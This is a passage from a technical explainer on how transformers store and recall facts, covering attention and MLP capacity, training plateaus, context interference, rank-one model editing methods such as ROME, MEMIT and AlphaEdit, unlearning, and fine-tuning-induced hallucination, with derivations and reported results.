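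The summed answers also interfere with one another. The output contains about R + D answer vectors, which add noise of about √((R + D)/d) to every score. The dimension d must therefore be at least as large as R and D, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 subjects, ten relations and 100 answers per relation, the attention layer needs on the order of a million weights for 100,000 facts. It needs fewer weights per fact when there are at least as many relations as answers per relation.

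Alternatively, the MLP can store the facts. The heads pass on the subject and relation embeddings unchanged, and the MLP receives their sum. Its nonlinearity can give each subject-relation pair its own output. The number of MLP weights must grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts, as for the MLP memories described earlier, but d can be much smaller than in the attention-only version.

These are existence proofs, so the researchers also trained models of many shapes. For each model, they searched for the largest set of facts it could learn with at least 99 per cent accuracy. The size of this set grew in proportion to the total number of attention and MLP weights. With a fixed set of 1,024 facts, they could shrink the MLP and enlarge the attention layer, or the reverse, and keep accuracy close to 100 per cent. Accuracy fell only when the attention layer became too small to filter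 the tokens.

Training can therefore spread facts over both components. This fits Lv and colleagues' earlier finding that an attention head and an MLP in GPT-2 small both contributed to looking up capitals. It does not tell us how a large model divides facts between the two, since other tasks also compete for the same weights.

### "Some capital" before the right capital

Nichani and colleagues also tracked the loss while training a simplified model with orthogonal embeddings and no softmax in the attention layer. The training data had 16 subjects and four relations with eight answers each. The loss started at ln 32 (3.47), the value for guessing among all 32 answers. It then dropped to ln 8 (2.08) and stayed there for a while before falling to zero.

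A model that uses the relation but ignores the subject achieves a loss of ln D. Asked for the capital of France, it would name a random capital. The researchers call this a form of hallucination, because the answer is plausible but wrong. A model with softmax attention and random embeddings went through a similar stage.

They proved that this stage occurs if there are many noise tokens and at least 8R√(2D) subjects. For four relations with eight answers each, the minimum is 128 subjects. The stage occurred in the experiment with only 16, so the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary.

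Counting bits helps explain the order. The model has to learn which answers belong to each relation, and which of these answers each subject has. With 10,000 subjects, ten relations, 100 answers per relation and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the first part takes about 10,000 bits and the second about 660,000. Every fact about a relation also provides evidence about which answers belong to it, but only one fact specifies the capital of France.

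### How much of this needs attention?

To see what attention adds, we can leave it out and give a linear associative memory the sum of the subject and relation embeddings as its query. We assume that all token embeddings are orthogonal, all facts are equally common, the weight matrix W starts at zero, and every possible combination of answers occurs equally often among the subjects.

By symmetry, only two numbers in W then matter. X is the amount by which a relation raises its own answers above those of other relations, and Y is the amount by which a subject raises its own answers above the rest. The probability of the correct answer is

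$$p=\frac{e^{X}}{e^{X}+R-1}\cdot\frac{e^{Y}}{e^{Y}+D-1}.$$

The first factor is the probability of choosing an answer that fits the relation. The second is the probability of choosing the right one among these D answers. The loss is therefore the sum of a relation part, which starts at ln R, and a subject part, which starts at ln D. Once the memory has learned the relations, only ln D remains, as in the transformer.

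Each step of gradient descent with step size η changes the two numbers by

$$\frac{\eta}{D\,(e^{X}+R-1)}\quad\text{for }X\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\eta\,D}{SR\,(e^{Y}+D-1)}\quad\text{for }Y.$$

These steps are the same as in the earlier recursion for a single fact, but with different frequencies. Each answer is shared by S/D subjects, so the pair of "capital of" and a given answer occurs S/D times as often as the pair of a given subject and its answer. X therefore grows S/D times as fast as Y at the start.

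Take four relations with eight answers each. There are 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations of answers, and each belongs to one subject. With a step size of one, training proceeds as follows:

| Step | Probability of an answer that fits the relation | Probability of the right one among these | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 12.5% | 3.47 |
| 100 | 71% | 12.6% | 2.41 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 13.2% | 2.05 |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 20% | 1.59 |
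| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 79% | 0.23 |

After 1,000 steps the memory nearly always gives an answer of the right kind but has learned almost nothing about individual subjects. Learning the relation first therefore doesn't require attention. This order follows from the frequencies, as does the advantage of common facts over rare ones. Li, Di and colleagues found a similar imbalance between subjects and relations, and Muon largely removed it.

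Attention changes the shape of the loss curve. In the linear memory, the subject part of the loss starts falling at the first step and looks flat only because the relation part falls much faster. In a transformer, a token's effect on an answer is the product of an attention weight and a value-output weight. If both start close to zero, each receives only a small gradient until the other has grown, so the loss barely moves for a long time and then drops quickly.

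Attention also produces the relation-first stage in more cases. When each answer belongs to a single subject, as each capital belongs to one country, D equals S and relations lose their head start of S/D. With 200 countries and ten such relations, the linear memory's first training step strengthens relations and subjects about equally. But in the simplified attention model, all 200 facts about a relation train the same attention weight. The gradient formulas imply that a relation's weights initially grow about S/√(RD) times as fast as a subject's, which is more than four times as fast in this example.

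### The plateau in invented biographies

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025), by Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues, describes the same sequence in transformers trained on biographies of invented people. The models first learned general statistics, such as which answers are common for each kind of question. Their loss then plateaued near the best value a model can reach without knowing anything about individuals. They learned facts about particular people only after this plateau.

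The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people. The linear memory predicts this too. With twice as many people, each one appears half as often, so Y grows at a rate proportional to 1/S. We therefore can't tell from this measurement whether attention contributes to the plateau.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave a model the attention patterns of another model that was further along in training, which shortened the plateau. Part of the plateau is evidently the time the model needs to learn where to attend. A skewed distribution, in which some people appear much more often than others, also shortened it. This is hard to explain with an orthogonal linear memory, because training on one person never helps with another. But a transformer can use the attention patterns it learned from common people to find the names of rare ones.

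Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derived the length of such a plateau for a simpler task. The input is a sequence of ℓ random vectors, and the target is an unknown matrix times the last vector. The model must learn both the matrix and the fact that only the last position matters. Let w measure how far it has learned the matrix, and let a be the lead of the last position's attention score over the others. Near the start of training,

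$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{1+a}{\ell\sqrt d},\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=\frac{w}{\ell\sqrt d}.$$

Both start at zero, so attention cannot improve until the matrix has begun to improve. After that, each speeds up the other. Progress is slow at first because attention is spread evenly, so the relevant vector gets only 1/ℓ of it. The time needed to leave the plateau grows like ℓ√d times a logarithm.

In two-layer transformers trained with Adam, the length of the plateau scaled as ℓ^0.80 and d^1.29. The theory correctly predicts that the plateau lengthens with ℓ and d, but it does not match the measured exponents, which also depended on the optimizer and the architecture.

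Repetition shortens the plateau, both within a sequence and across sequences. If the relevant vector appears n times in a sequence, the theoretical plateau is n times shorter. If the same vector takes the relevant position in half of all sequences and d is 64, the plateau is about four times shorter, even when the loss is measured on sequences without that vector. The benefit is temporary, because uneven data slows learning later and can cause overfitting in more realistic models. The task has no stored facts and uses squared error, but it shows how skewed data could shorten the plateau in the biographies.

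Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, explain the plateau by token frequency. Each biography inserts a name into a template such as "[Name] grew up in", and the template's words occur far more often than any name. In their analysis of a one-layer transformer, the model therefore learns what the template implies before what the name implies. They tested this on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Its answers to any given template varied less from person to person during the plateau than after it, as one would expect if the model mostly ignored the names during the plateau.

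Learning is less orderly on ordinary text. *LensLapse* (2026), a tool for inspecting models at different stages of training, tracked a prompt whose correct continuation is "Tokyo". In the middle of training, the probability of "the" peaked and then declined, and the probability of "Tokyo" rose only later, with setbacks. The common continuation that came first was a generic word rather than another capital. This could not happen with "the" in the artificial task, because no relation has it as an answer. These are single prompts in small models, so they illustrate the process but don't establish how common it is.

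Fully trained models may remain at a similar stage for rare topics. Smith and colleagues describe the lowest part of their recall curve as "a floor of templated fabrication", where models produce references that have the right form but do not exist. The resemblance is suggestive, but they examined models only after training, so they could not see whether the models had ever left a plateau.

### Long sequences need more data or more dimensions

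The noise tokens in Nichani and colleagues' task have no answers of their own, but in a real sentence, several words may be connected with stored facts. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) studies this harder situation. Each of N tokens has one answer, and each training sequence contains ℓ tokens drawn at random from the same N. An extra vector marks one of the ℓ tokens, and the model must give that token's answer. It has to learn both what the mark means and all N token-answer pairs.

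The researchers analysed three steps of gradient descent, a small one followed by two large ones. The first step stores a rough version of the pairs in the value matrix, the second uses that matrix to train attention, and the third stores the pairs again using the trained attention. Because attention is uniform during the first step, the matrix mixes each answer with all the tokens in its sequences. If this mixture is too noisy, attention does not learn to pick out the marked token.

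For an attention layer without an MLP and T training sequences, success requires, up to logarithmic factors,

$$d^2\;\gtrsim\;\max\!\left(N,\;\frac{N^{2/3}\,\ell^{8/3}}{T^{4/3}}\right).$$

The first term is the capacity limit of a linear memory. The second comes from having to find the right token. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and about as many training sequences. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term is negligible until the sequences reach about 300 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, it raises the required number of weights from 10,000 to about 215,000. Ten times as many training sequences would bring the requirement back to 10,000.

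Simulations supported the formula. When sequence length grew in proportion to N and the number of training sequences in proportion to N ln N, the required d² grew as N^2.02, close to the predicted N^2. With N^1.5 training sequences, the exponent fell to 1.42, compared with a predicted value of about 1.3. Adding an MLP reduced the number of dimensions needed, but the MLP had to be so wide that the total number of weights increased.

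The penalty for long sequences is partly specific to early training. When Vural and colleagues trained the attention-only model with Adam for 16 passes over the data, the required size came close to the capacity limit even for long sequences. Longer sequences and smaller datasets still made learning harder at each stage. The researchers suspect that a normalization layer could remove much of the second term, which arises because the average token embedding is not zero. They suggest training on short, informative sequences first, which resembles how developers extend models to long texts.

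### When examples supply the relation

Sometimes the prompt does not name the relation. In "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", the model has to infer from the examples that the relation is nationality. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a one-layer transformer can learn to do this. Its MLP already stores the facts and stays fixed. Given the sum of any two parts of a fact (subject, relation or answer), the MLP can retrieve the third. Fine-tuning only has to teach the attention layer how to use this memory. The model first predicts the relation and then uses it to find the answer.

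A sum over tokens does not record which answer belongs to which subject. Suppose Jack was born in Boston and works in New York, while Alice was born in New York and works in Boston. The prompt "Jack → Boston, Alice → New York, Bob → ?" asks where Bob was born. If attention gives all four example tokens the same weight, their sum fits "was born in" and "works in" equally well.

The trained model solves this by paying more attention to one example than to the other. In the researchers' MLP, which squares its inputs, the lead of the correct relation over the confusing one is proportional to

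$$(v_{\text{Jack}}-v_{\text{Alice}})\,(v_{\text{Boston}}-v_{\text{New York}}),$$

where each v is the attention weight of that token. With equal weights the lead is zero. With weights of 0.4 for Jack and Boston and 0.1 for Alice and New York, it is positive, because the sum now mainly represents the first pair. Training begins by giving the two pairs equal weight, and the model stays undecided between the two relations until a small random change favours one pair.

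A linear memory couldn't use this trick, for the same reason that it cannot store the Polish and Indonesian flags.

The model needs little fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues proved that the number of training sequences only has to grow as a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects, and in their experiments eight sequences were often enough. The model learns how to use facts it has already stored, so the fine-tuning also works for subjects that the training sequences never mentioned. The proof relies on a hand-built MLP and on training data that includes the relation as an intermediate step. Without this step, the model in the proof cannot exceed one-third accuracy. In small experiments with a pretrained MLP, the attention layer still learned to favour one pair.

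*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) studies a closely related task. According to Huang and colleagues, the relations in that task never share answers, so a single answer in the prompt can be enough to identify the relation. In their own task, Boston can be either a birthplace or a workplace, so the model needs the whole pair to identify the relation.

### When other words change the answer

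If attention picks the wrong words, a model can give a wrong answer although it has stored the right one. In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (2024), Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues showed that adding text to a prompt without changing the question could change which fact several language models recalled. They called this "context hijacking" and concluded that the models may behave like associative memories, in which certain tokens trigger an answer whether or not their meaning supports it.

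To study the mechanism, they trained a one-layer transformer on sequences whose tokens all relate to a hidden concept. The model has to produce another token related to that concept. Each token in the sequence contributes some evidence, so no single token is the query, and enough misleading tokens can change the result.

The attention-only construction shows how this could happen with ordinary facts. Suppose a prompt about the capital of France also mentions Germany. The score of Paris is the attention weight on "France" plus the weight on "capital of", and the score of Berlin is the weight on "Germany" plus that same weight. Paris scores higher only if "France" gets more attention than "Germany". The stored facts are the same whichever city scores higher. An unrelated word such as "calculator" interferes less in this model, because it has no link to any capital and only takes attention away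 from the relevant words.

Researchers therefore need to distinguish between kinds of added text. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) does this by putting different text before "The capital of Germany is". Some of it is irrelevant, such as "Computers are useful", while other examples concern another country or falsely name Munich as the capital.

False claims in the prompt strongly affect a model's answers. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts containing a false statement that conflicted with a memorized fact. Replacing a brief false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. This is not necessarily a failure of recall, since a model must sometimes follow its prompt to work with new documents.

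Irrelevant text is a clearer test, and it still causes errors in recent models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) tested its model on factual questions accompanied by documents that did not contain the answer. Scores were 30 to 40 per cent lower than on the same questions without documents. After the model was trained on questions surrounded by irrelevant text, the drop shrank to 10 per cent. Most of the lost answers were therefore already in the model's weights, and the model had to learn which part of the prompt to use as the query.

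## Changing or deleting one fact in a trained model

Facts go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct one is expensive. If a layer works as a linear associative memory, adding a single outer product to its matrix should be enough to correct the fact. Since 2022, researchers have built several editing methods on this idea, and the results are also evidence of how closely real layers resemble the linear model.

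### The smallest change that stores a new pair

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, derived the update for a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They treat W as a memory that maps each old query embedding e_i to an output vector v_i. They look for a new matrix Ŵ that gives exactly the output v for one query e and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as possible:

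$$\min_{\hat W}\sum_i\lVert \hat W e_i-v_i\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W e=v .$$

Suppose that W already has the smallest possible squared error on the old pairs. Any change then adds exactly the sum of ‖(Ŵ − W)e_i‖² to that error, because the terms linear in the change cancel at a minimum. Keeping this sum small while correcting the output for e is a standard problem. A Lagrange multiplier λ (here a vector that enforces the constraint) gives

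$$(\hat W-W)\,Q=\lambda e^\top,\qquad Q=\sum_i e_i e_i^\top .$$

Multiplying by the inverse of Q and choosing λ to satisfy the constraint gives

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v-We)\,e^\top Q^{-1}}{e^\top Q^{-1}e}.$$

The change to W is a single outer product. Its left vector is v − We, the difference between the desired and current outputs, and its right vector is the query e multiplied by Q⁻¹, which shrinks the components of e along directions common among the old queries. Q is the covariance of the queries (without subtracting their mean) times a constant that cancels, so it can be estimated from a sample of text. If the old queries covered all directions evenly, the formula would reduce to the outer product of v − We with e.

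In the example of capitals used earlier, suppose the memory stores only France, with the query (0.8, 0.6), and Italy, with the query (1, 0). The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) then outputs exactly the vectors for Paris and Rome. Changing the capital of France to Tokyo, a deliberately false edit of the kind researchers use in tests, requires changing the output for France by (0.2, −1.4). A plain outer product also changes the output for Italy by 0.8 times as much, because the two queries overlap by 0.8. In ROME's formula, Q⁻¹e is (0, 1.67), which is perpendicular to the query for Italy, so the output for Italy doesn't change.

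| | Top answer for France | Italy: score of Paris | Italy: score of Tokyo | Italy: score of Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | Paris | 0.80 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| Plain outer product | Tokyo | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| ROME | Tokyo | 0.80 | −0.60 | 1.00 |

The plain edit also changes the recalled capital of Italy to Tokyo. ROME avoids this, but its change to the matrix is 1.67 times as large because it can use only the part of France's query that Italy's query does not share.

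If the memory also holds Japan, with the query (0.6, −0.8), no direction is perpendicular to the queries for both Italy and Japan. ROME then shifts the output for Italy by 59 per cent of the shift for France, and the output for Japan by 35 per cent in the opposite direction. The plain edit would shift the output for Italy by 80 per cent and leave the output for Japan unchanged. ROME's total squared disturbance is smaller, but it affects two other facts instead of one.

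### From the formula to a transformer

To use the formula, Meng and colleagues had to choose a layer, a query and an output. They used causal tracing to choose the layer. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the embeddings of the subject, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored some activations to their values from the run without noise. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring feed-forward outputs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

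ROME therefore edits the second feed-forward matrix of one middle layer. The query is the matrix's input at the last token of the subject, averaged over random preceding texts. This vector represents "France" rather than "France, capital of", so the output has to include everything the layer contributes about France. The researchers use gradient descent to adjust the output until the rest of the network predicts the new answer. The optimization also penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "France is a".

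"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" reports tests of single edits on CounterFact, a collection of false statements written for the purpose. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96 per cent when the prompt was reworded. For related subjects that should have kept the old answer, the old answer was more probable than the new one in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 78 per cent before editing. Fine-tuning one layer on the new statement also reached 100 per cent on the edited prompts, but only 40 per cent on the related subjects.

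These tests are lenient because they compare only two answers. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) retested single edits under conditions closer to real use. On one set of questions, ROME's success rate fell from 96 to 59 per cent.

### Writing many facts

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, the main difference is that MEMIT replaces ROME's exact constraint with one more squared error to minimise. Stack the new queries as the columns of a matrix K, and the missing parts of their outputs as the columns of R. The best change is then

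$$\hat W-W=R\,K^\top\bigl(Q+KK^\top\bigr)^{-1}.$$

For a single fact, this update is ROME's change multiplied by q/(1 + q), where q = eᵀQ⁻¹e. In the two-capital example, q is 1, so the output for France is the average of the old and new outputs, and Paris and Tokyo tie. In practice, a tunable factor sets the weight given to the old queries.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, it edits six layers from the bottom up. The first supplies a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on. After MEMIT made 10,000 edits at once, GPT-J gave the new answer to 97 per cent of the edited questions and 90 per cent of reworded ones. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it gave the new answer to 21 per cent of the edited questions and lost almost all its accuracy on unrelated ones.

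Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, made the protection of old facts stricter. They collected the queries of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and built a matrix P that keeps only the part of a vector lying in directions those queries do not use. For a first edit, their formula reduces to

$$\hat W-W=\frac{(v-We)\,(Pe)^\top}{1+e^\top Pe}.$$

An edit cannot affect the outputs of queries that have no component in the directions it changes. In the two-capital example, the only direction left for editing France is (0, 1), the same one that ROME finds. Adding Japan to the memory leaves no direction for the edit.

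Real queries are seldom exactly zero in any direction, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in Q is below 0.01. This makes the guarantee approximate. The total squared disturbance of the old outputs can reach 0.01 times the squared size of the change, so it can grow as edits accumulate. The guarantee also covers only facts whose queries resemble the sample. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, applied 100 at a time, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 99 per cent of cases, compared with 66 per cent for MEMIT. But the score on related subjects fell from 89 to 68 per cent.

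### Damage from long sequences of edits

Real corrections arrive one after another, and this is where editing has failed most clearly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already found that ROME and MEMIT increasingly damaged other facts as edits accumulated. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table gives the percentage of edits for which the new answer was more probable than the old one:

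| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99 | 49 | 69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 48 | 48 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49 | 48 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48 | 98 |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so after 5,000 edits the models no longer favoured the new answers. The researchers could not say whether GPT-J's recovery was real or an artefact of the evaluation. Scores on general language tests declined more gradually, and those of GPT-J and GPT-2 XL did not collapse even after 10,000 edits. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2 at 2,000 edits. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this breaks the assumption that a change in the matrix reaches the residual stream unaltered.

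*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the damage to weight growth. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, every edit can change the weights by a similar amount, so the upper bound on the total change grows in proportion to the number of edits, t. If Q includes the queries of earlier edits, as in AlphaEdit, its inverse shrinks like 1/t, and the changes add up to about ln t. Writing all the edits at once gives a sum of t terms multiplied by an inverse of order 1/t, so the total stays bounded.

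They then derived a sequential update that reaches the same matrix as a single batch. With equal weights on old and new pairs, it is

$$W_t=W_{t-1}+\bigl[(v_t-W_0e_t)-(W_{t-1}-W_0)e_t\bigr]\,e_t^\top Q_t^{-1},$$

where W₀ is the original matrix and Q_t includes all queries up to edit t. The second term in the square brackets subtracts what earlier edits already contribute to the output for the new query. Without it, the memory counts that contribution twice. The equivalence is exact only if the queries and targets come from the original model and no edited layer changes the input of another.

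In Qwen3-8B, the method's success rate on CounterFact fell only from 99 per cent after 1,000 separate edits to 91 per cent after 10,000, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 72.5 to 70.5. But after 10,000 edits, only 49 per cent of reworded prompts produced the new answer, and the model kept its original output on just 9 per cent of the prompts that the edits should not have affected. Evidently, edits can damage many neighbouring facts even when the weights remain stable and general scores remain good.

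Other groups have also enabled models to withstand more edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) found that weights grow rapidly as models collapse. With its method for controlling the size of the weights, models showed no clear degradation over about 20,000 single edits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, attribute the loss of general ability to edits that disrupt the largest singular directions of the weight matrices. Protecting these directions improved results in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

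*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) points instead to directions in which the layer's outputs normally vary very little, so even a small edit is large by comparison. This account concerns outputs and the other concerns weights, so both could be right. The evidence for the output account is uneven, because the size of the disturbance relative to normal variation correlated strongly with failure for ROME and MEMIT but not significantly for AlphaEdit.

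Ren and colleagues also compared editing with SCR, a simple alternative that stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. The models wrote full answers, which another language model judged. In a sequence of edits to Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit answered 69 per cent of the edited questions correctly, while ROME's accuracy collapsed. SCR did better than every method that changed weights, but it answered more slowly. This evidence suggests that retrieval is the safer choice for someone who just wants a model to use current facts, though the largest model tested had only 14 billion weights.

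### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Success on an edited prompt shows that the edited layer can influence the answer, but not that the layer held the old fact. ROME's formula works for any matrix and any nonzero query, so it produces the desired output exactly even when applied to a matrix of zeros, which stores nothing. Researchers still often cite editing as evidence that transformers store facts in linear memories. Wang and colleagues, for example, rely on it when they treat feed-forward layers as associative memories in their analysis of Muon.

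In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works best at the layers where causal tracing finds it, as it should if editing overwrites a stored fact. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they used causal tracing to estimate how much information about the fact each layer carried, then edited the same fact at different layers.

Tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. ROME achieved at least 96 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. Tracing did not help much with erasing or strengthening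 a fact either. Across all variants of the task and editing methods, it explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variation beyond the choice of layer.

One reply is that the storage hypothesis never required each fact to have a unique location. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that, because layers add their outputs to a shared residual stream, a strong edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. They also argue that tracing shows which vectors carry the information during a computation, and that this is a different question from which weights to change.

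The facts that an edit leaves unchanged are better evidence for the linear model. The formula guarantees the new output, but not that related subjects keep their answers or that the edit works in other contexts. ROME's single edits mostly did both. Ordinary fine-tuning also carried over to most reworded prompts, but it changed the answers for related subjects far more often. This difference suggests that the inputs to the edited layer separate subjects well enough for the layer to serve as a linear memory. It does not show that pretraining used the layer as one. The derivation assumes that W minimises squared error on old pairs, which is untested, and pretraining minimises the cross-entropy of the next token, not the error of one layer's output.

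### Consequences that an edit does not reach

Changing a fact should also change what follows from it. If the Space Needle moved to Paris, a visitor would need euros there. In a linear memory, adding an outer product affects other queries only to the extent that their embeddings overlap with the edited one, and this overlap need not match which facts follow from the edit. Consistent with this, Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so storing that the Space Needle is the landmark of Seattle does not store the answer to a question that gives Seattle and asks for its landmark.

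Ren and colleagues measured such effects with questions about aliases, reversed relations and other consequences. These are results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before it answers, after single edits:

| Method | Edited fact correct | Consequences correct |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3% | 4% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% | 9% |
| ROME | 36% | 18% |
| SCR (fact in the prompt) | 85% | 42% |

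After AlphaEdit's edits, the model got very few questions about the new fact's consequences right. But even with the new fact in the prompt, it got only half as many of these right as direct questions, and the ratio was the same for ROME. Some of the failures therefore reflect the model's limited reasoning rather than how the edit stores the fact. ROME's figure may also overstate its success, because a question that uses an alias has the same answer as the original, so repeating the new answer would count as correct.

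The missing consequences count against editing as a way to update a model, but the linear memory predicts them, so they don't count against it as a description of the edited layer. A stronger objection is Ren and colleagues' observation that an edited reasoning model could begin with the right token and then return to the outdated fact as it reasoned. This suggests that the old fact remained available elsewhere in the network, which could not happen if the fact were stored only in a single matrix.

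### Deleting a fact

Subtracting a pair's outer product from a Hebbian memory deletes the pair exactly, leaving the matrix that would exist if it had never been stored. Removing France from the three-capital Hebbian matrix lowers the score of Paris for the France query from 1.64 to 0.64. The remaining 0.64 is interference from Italy and contains no information about the deleted pair.

Deleting a fact from a trained memory is harder because training adjusts the strength of each pair to account for interference from the others. For example, training may have strengthened the Italy-Rome pair so that the query for Italy doesn't return Paris. Subtracting the France-Paris outer product leaves that adjustment in place, so the result differs from a memory trained without France.

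Removing many related facts can also lower their scores too far. Suppose the query and answer embeddings of one fact each overlap by 0.3 with those of 50 other facts on the deletion list. Subtracting one of the others lowers this fact's score 9% as much as subtracting the fact itself, so subtracting all 50 lowers it 4.5 times as much. The subtractions also lower the scores of related facts that should stay in the memory.

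Shah, Hu and Le, in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found a matching pattern in four language models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. They tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books and, separately, facts about United States senators. They gave each question an entanglement score, which is higher if the question mentions names closely linked to central figures in the source texts. Before unlearning, the models answered questions with higher scores correctly more often, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51.

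The effect of unlearning depended on the method. Training the model to continue the relevant prompts with generic text weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33, so well-connected facts were still the most likely to leak. Using gradient ascent to raise the loss on the unwanted facts, with a penalty for changing predictions on other text, made the correlation negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, so the best-connected facts became the least likely to leak.

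Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to shared parameters. Gradient ascent on many related facts repeatedly changes the weights those facts share, and the changes add up much as the 50 subtractions do in the linear memory. Training on generic continuations would correspond to adding a competing answer without removing the old outer product, which would explain why the fact can resurface.

To test for causation, the researchers rewrote questions to raise or lower their entanglement while keeping the meaning the same:

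| Rewriting | Correct after generic-text training | Correct after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Low entanglement made higher | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
| High entanglement made lower | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

A reworded question could recover most of the supposedly forgotten answers under either method, but the rewording that worked for one method reduced recall under the other. Naming an extra character or a specific law also gives the model a hint, which could account for some of the rise from 11 to 69 per cent, but not for the drop in recall that the same rewording caused after gradient ascent. The link to the linear memory is still indirect, because the entanglement score is based on names that occur together in the source texts, and the experiment did not measure whether their embeddings overlap inside the models.

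## Adding many new facts: forgetting and false answers

ROME and similar methods calculate a change to the weights for each chosen fact. Developers more often add knowledge by fine-tuning, continuing ordinary training on new examples. Afterwards, a model may give false answers to questions it used to answer correctly, even if none of the new examples related to those questions.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that models learned unfamiliar facts slowly and that their rate of false answers rose roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar facts they had learned. When trained only on unfamiliar facts, the model still answered 96 per cent of well-known questions correctly if training stopped early, but only 56 per cent if training continued until it had learned the new facts.

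### What one new fact does to an old one

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, explain the damage with a linear associative memory. Suppose the memory already stores that Milan is in Italy, and one step of gradient descent trains it on a new fact, that an invented town called Bergadena is in Greece. The earlier formula for the gradient, applied to this one example, gives the update

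$$\Delta W=\eta\Bigl(u_{\text{new}}-\sum_k p(k\mid \text{new})\,u_k\Bigr)e_{\text{new}}^\top ,$$

where e_new is the query embedding for Bergadena and u_new is the answer embedding for Greece. Multiplying by u_j on the left and by Milan's query embedding e_old on the right gives the change in the score of answer j for Milan:

$$\Delta s_{j,\text{old}}=\eta\;u_j^\top\Bigl(u_{\text{new}}-\sum_k p(k\mid \text{new})\,u_k\Bigr)\,(e_{\text{new}}\cdot e_{\text{old}}).$$

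Only the last factor in this formula, the overlap of the two queries, depends on Milan. The step moves Milan's scores in the same direction as Bergadena's, in proportion to the overlap.

Suppose the answer embeddings are orthogonal, the step size is one, and the memory currently gives Bergadena a 60 per cent chance of being in Italy and a 5 per cent chance of being in Greece. If the queries for Bergadena and Milan overlap by 0.7, a training step on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece also raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.67 and lowers Italy's by 0.42, so Italy's lead over Greece for Milan shrinks by 1.09. With an overlap of 0.03, which is typical of random vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the lead shrinks by only 0.05.

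In the earlier example of France and Italy, training on both facts eventually repaired the damage that learning one did to the other. But fine-tuning data usually leave out the old fact, so no later step repairs the damage to it.

### When interference adds up to forgetting

Now let the memory take one such step for each of n new facts, and let ρ_j be the overlap between the query of new fact j and a particular old query. If the answer embeddings are random, each new fact changes the score of an unrelated answer by about ηρ_j/√d in a random direction. As in the capacity calculation, these changes partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of about

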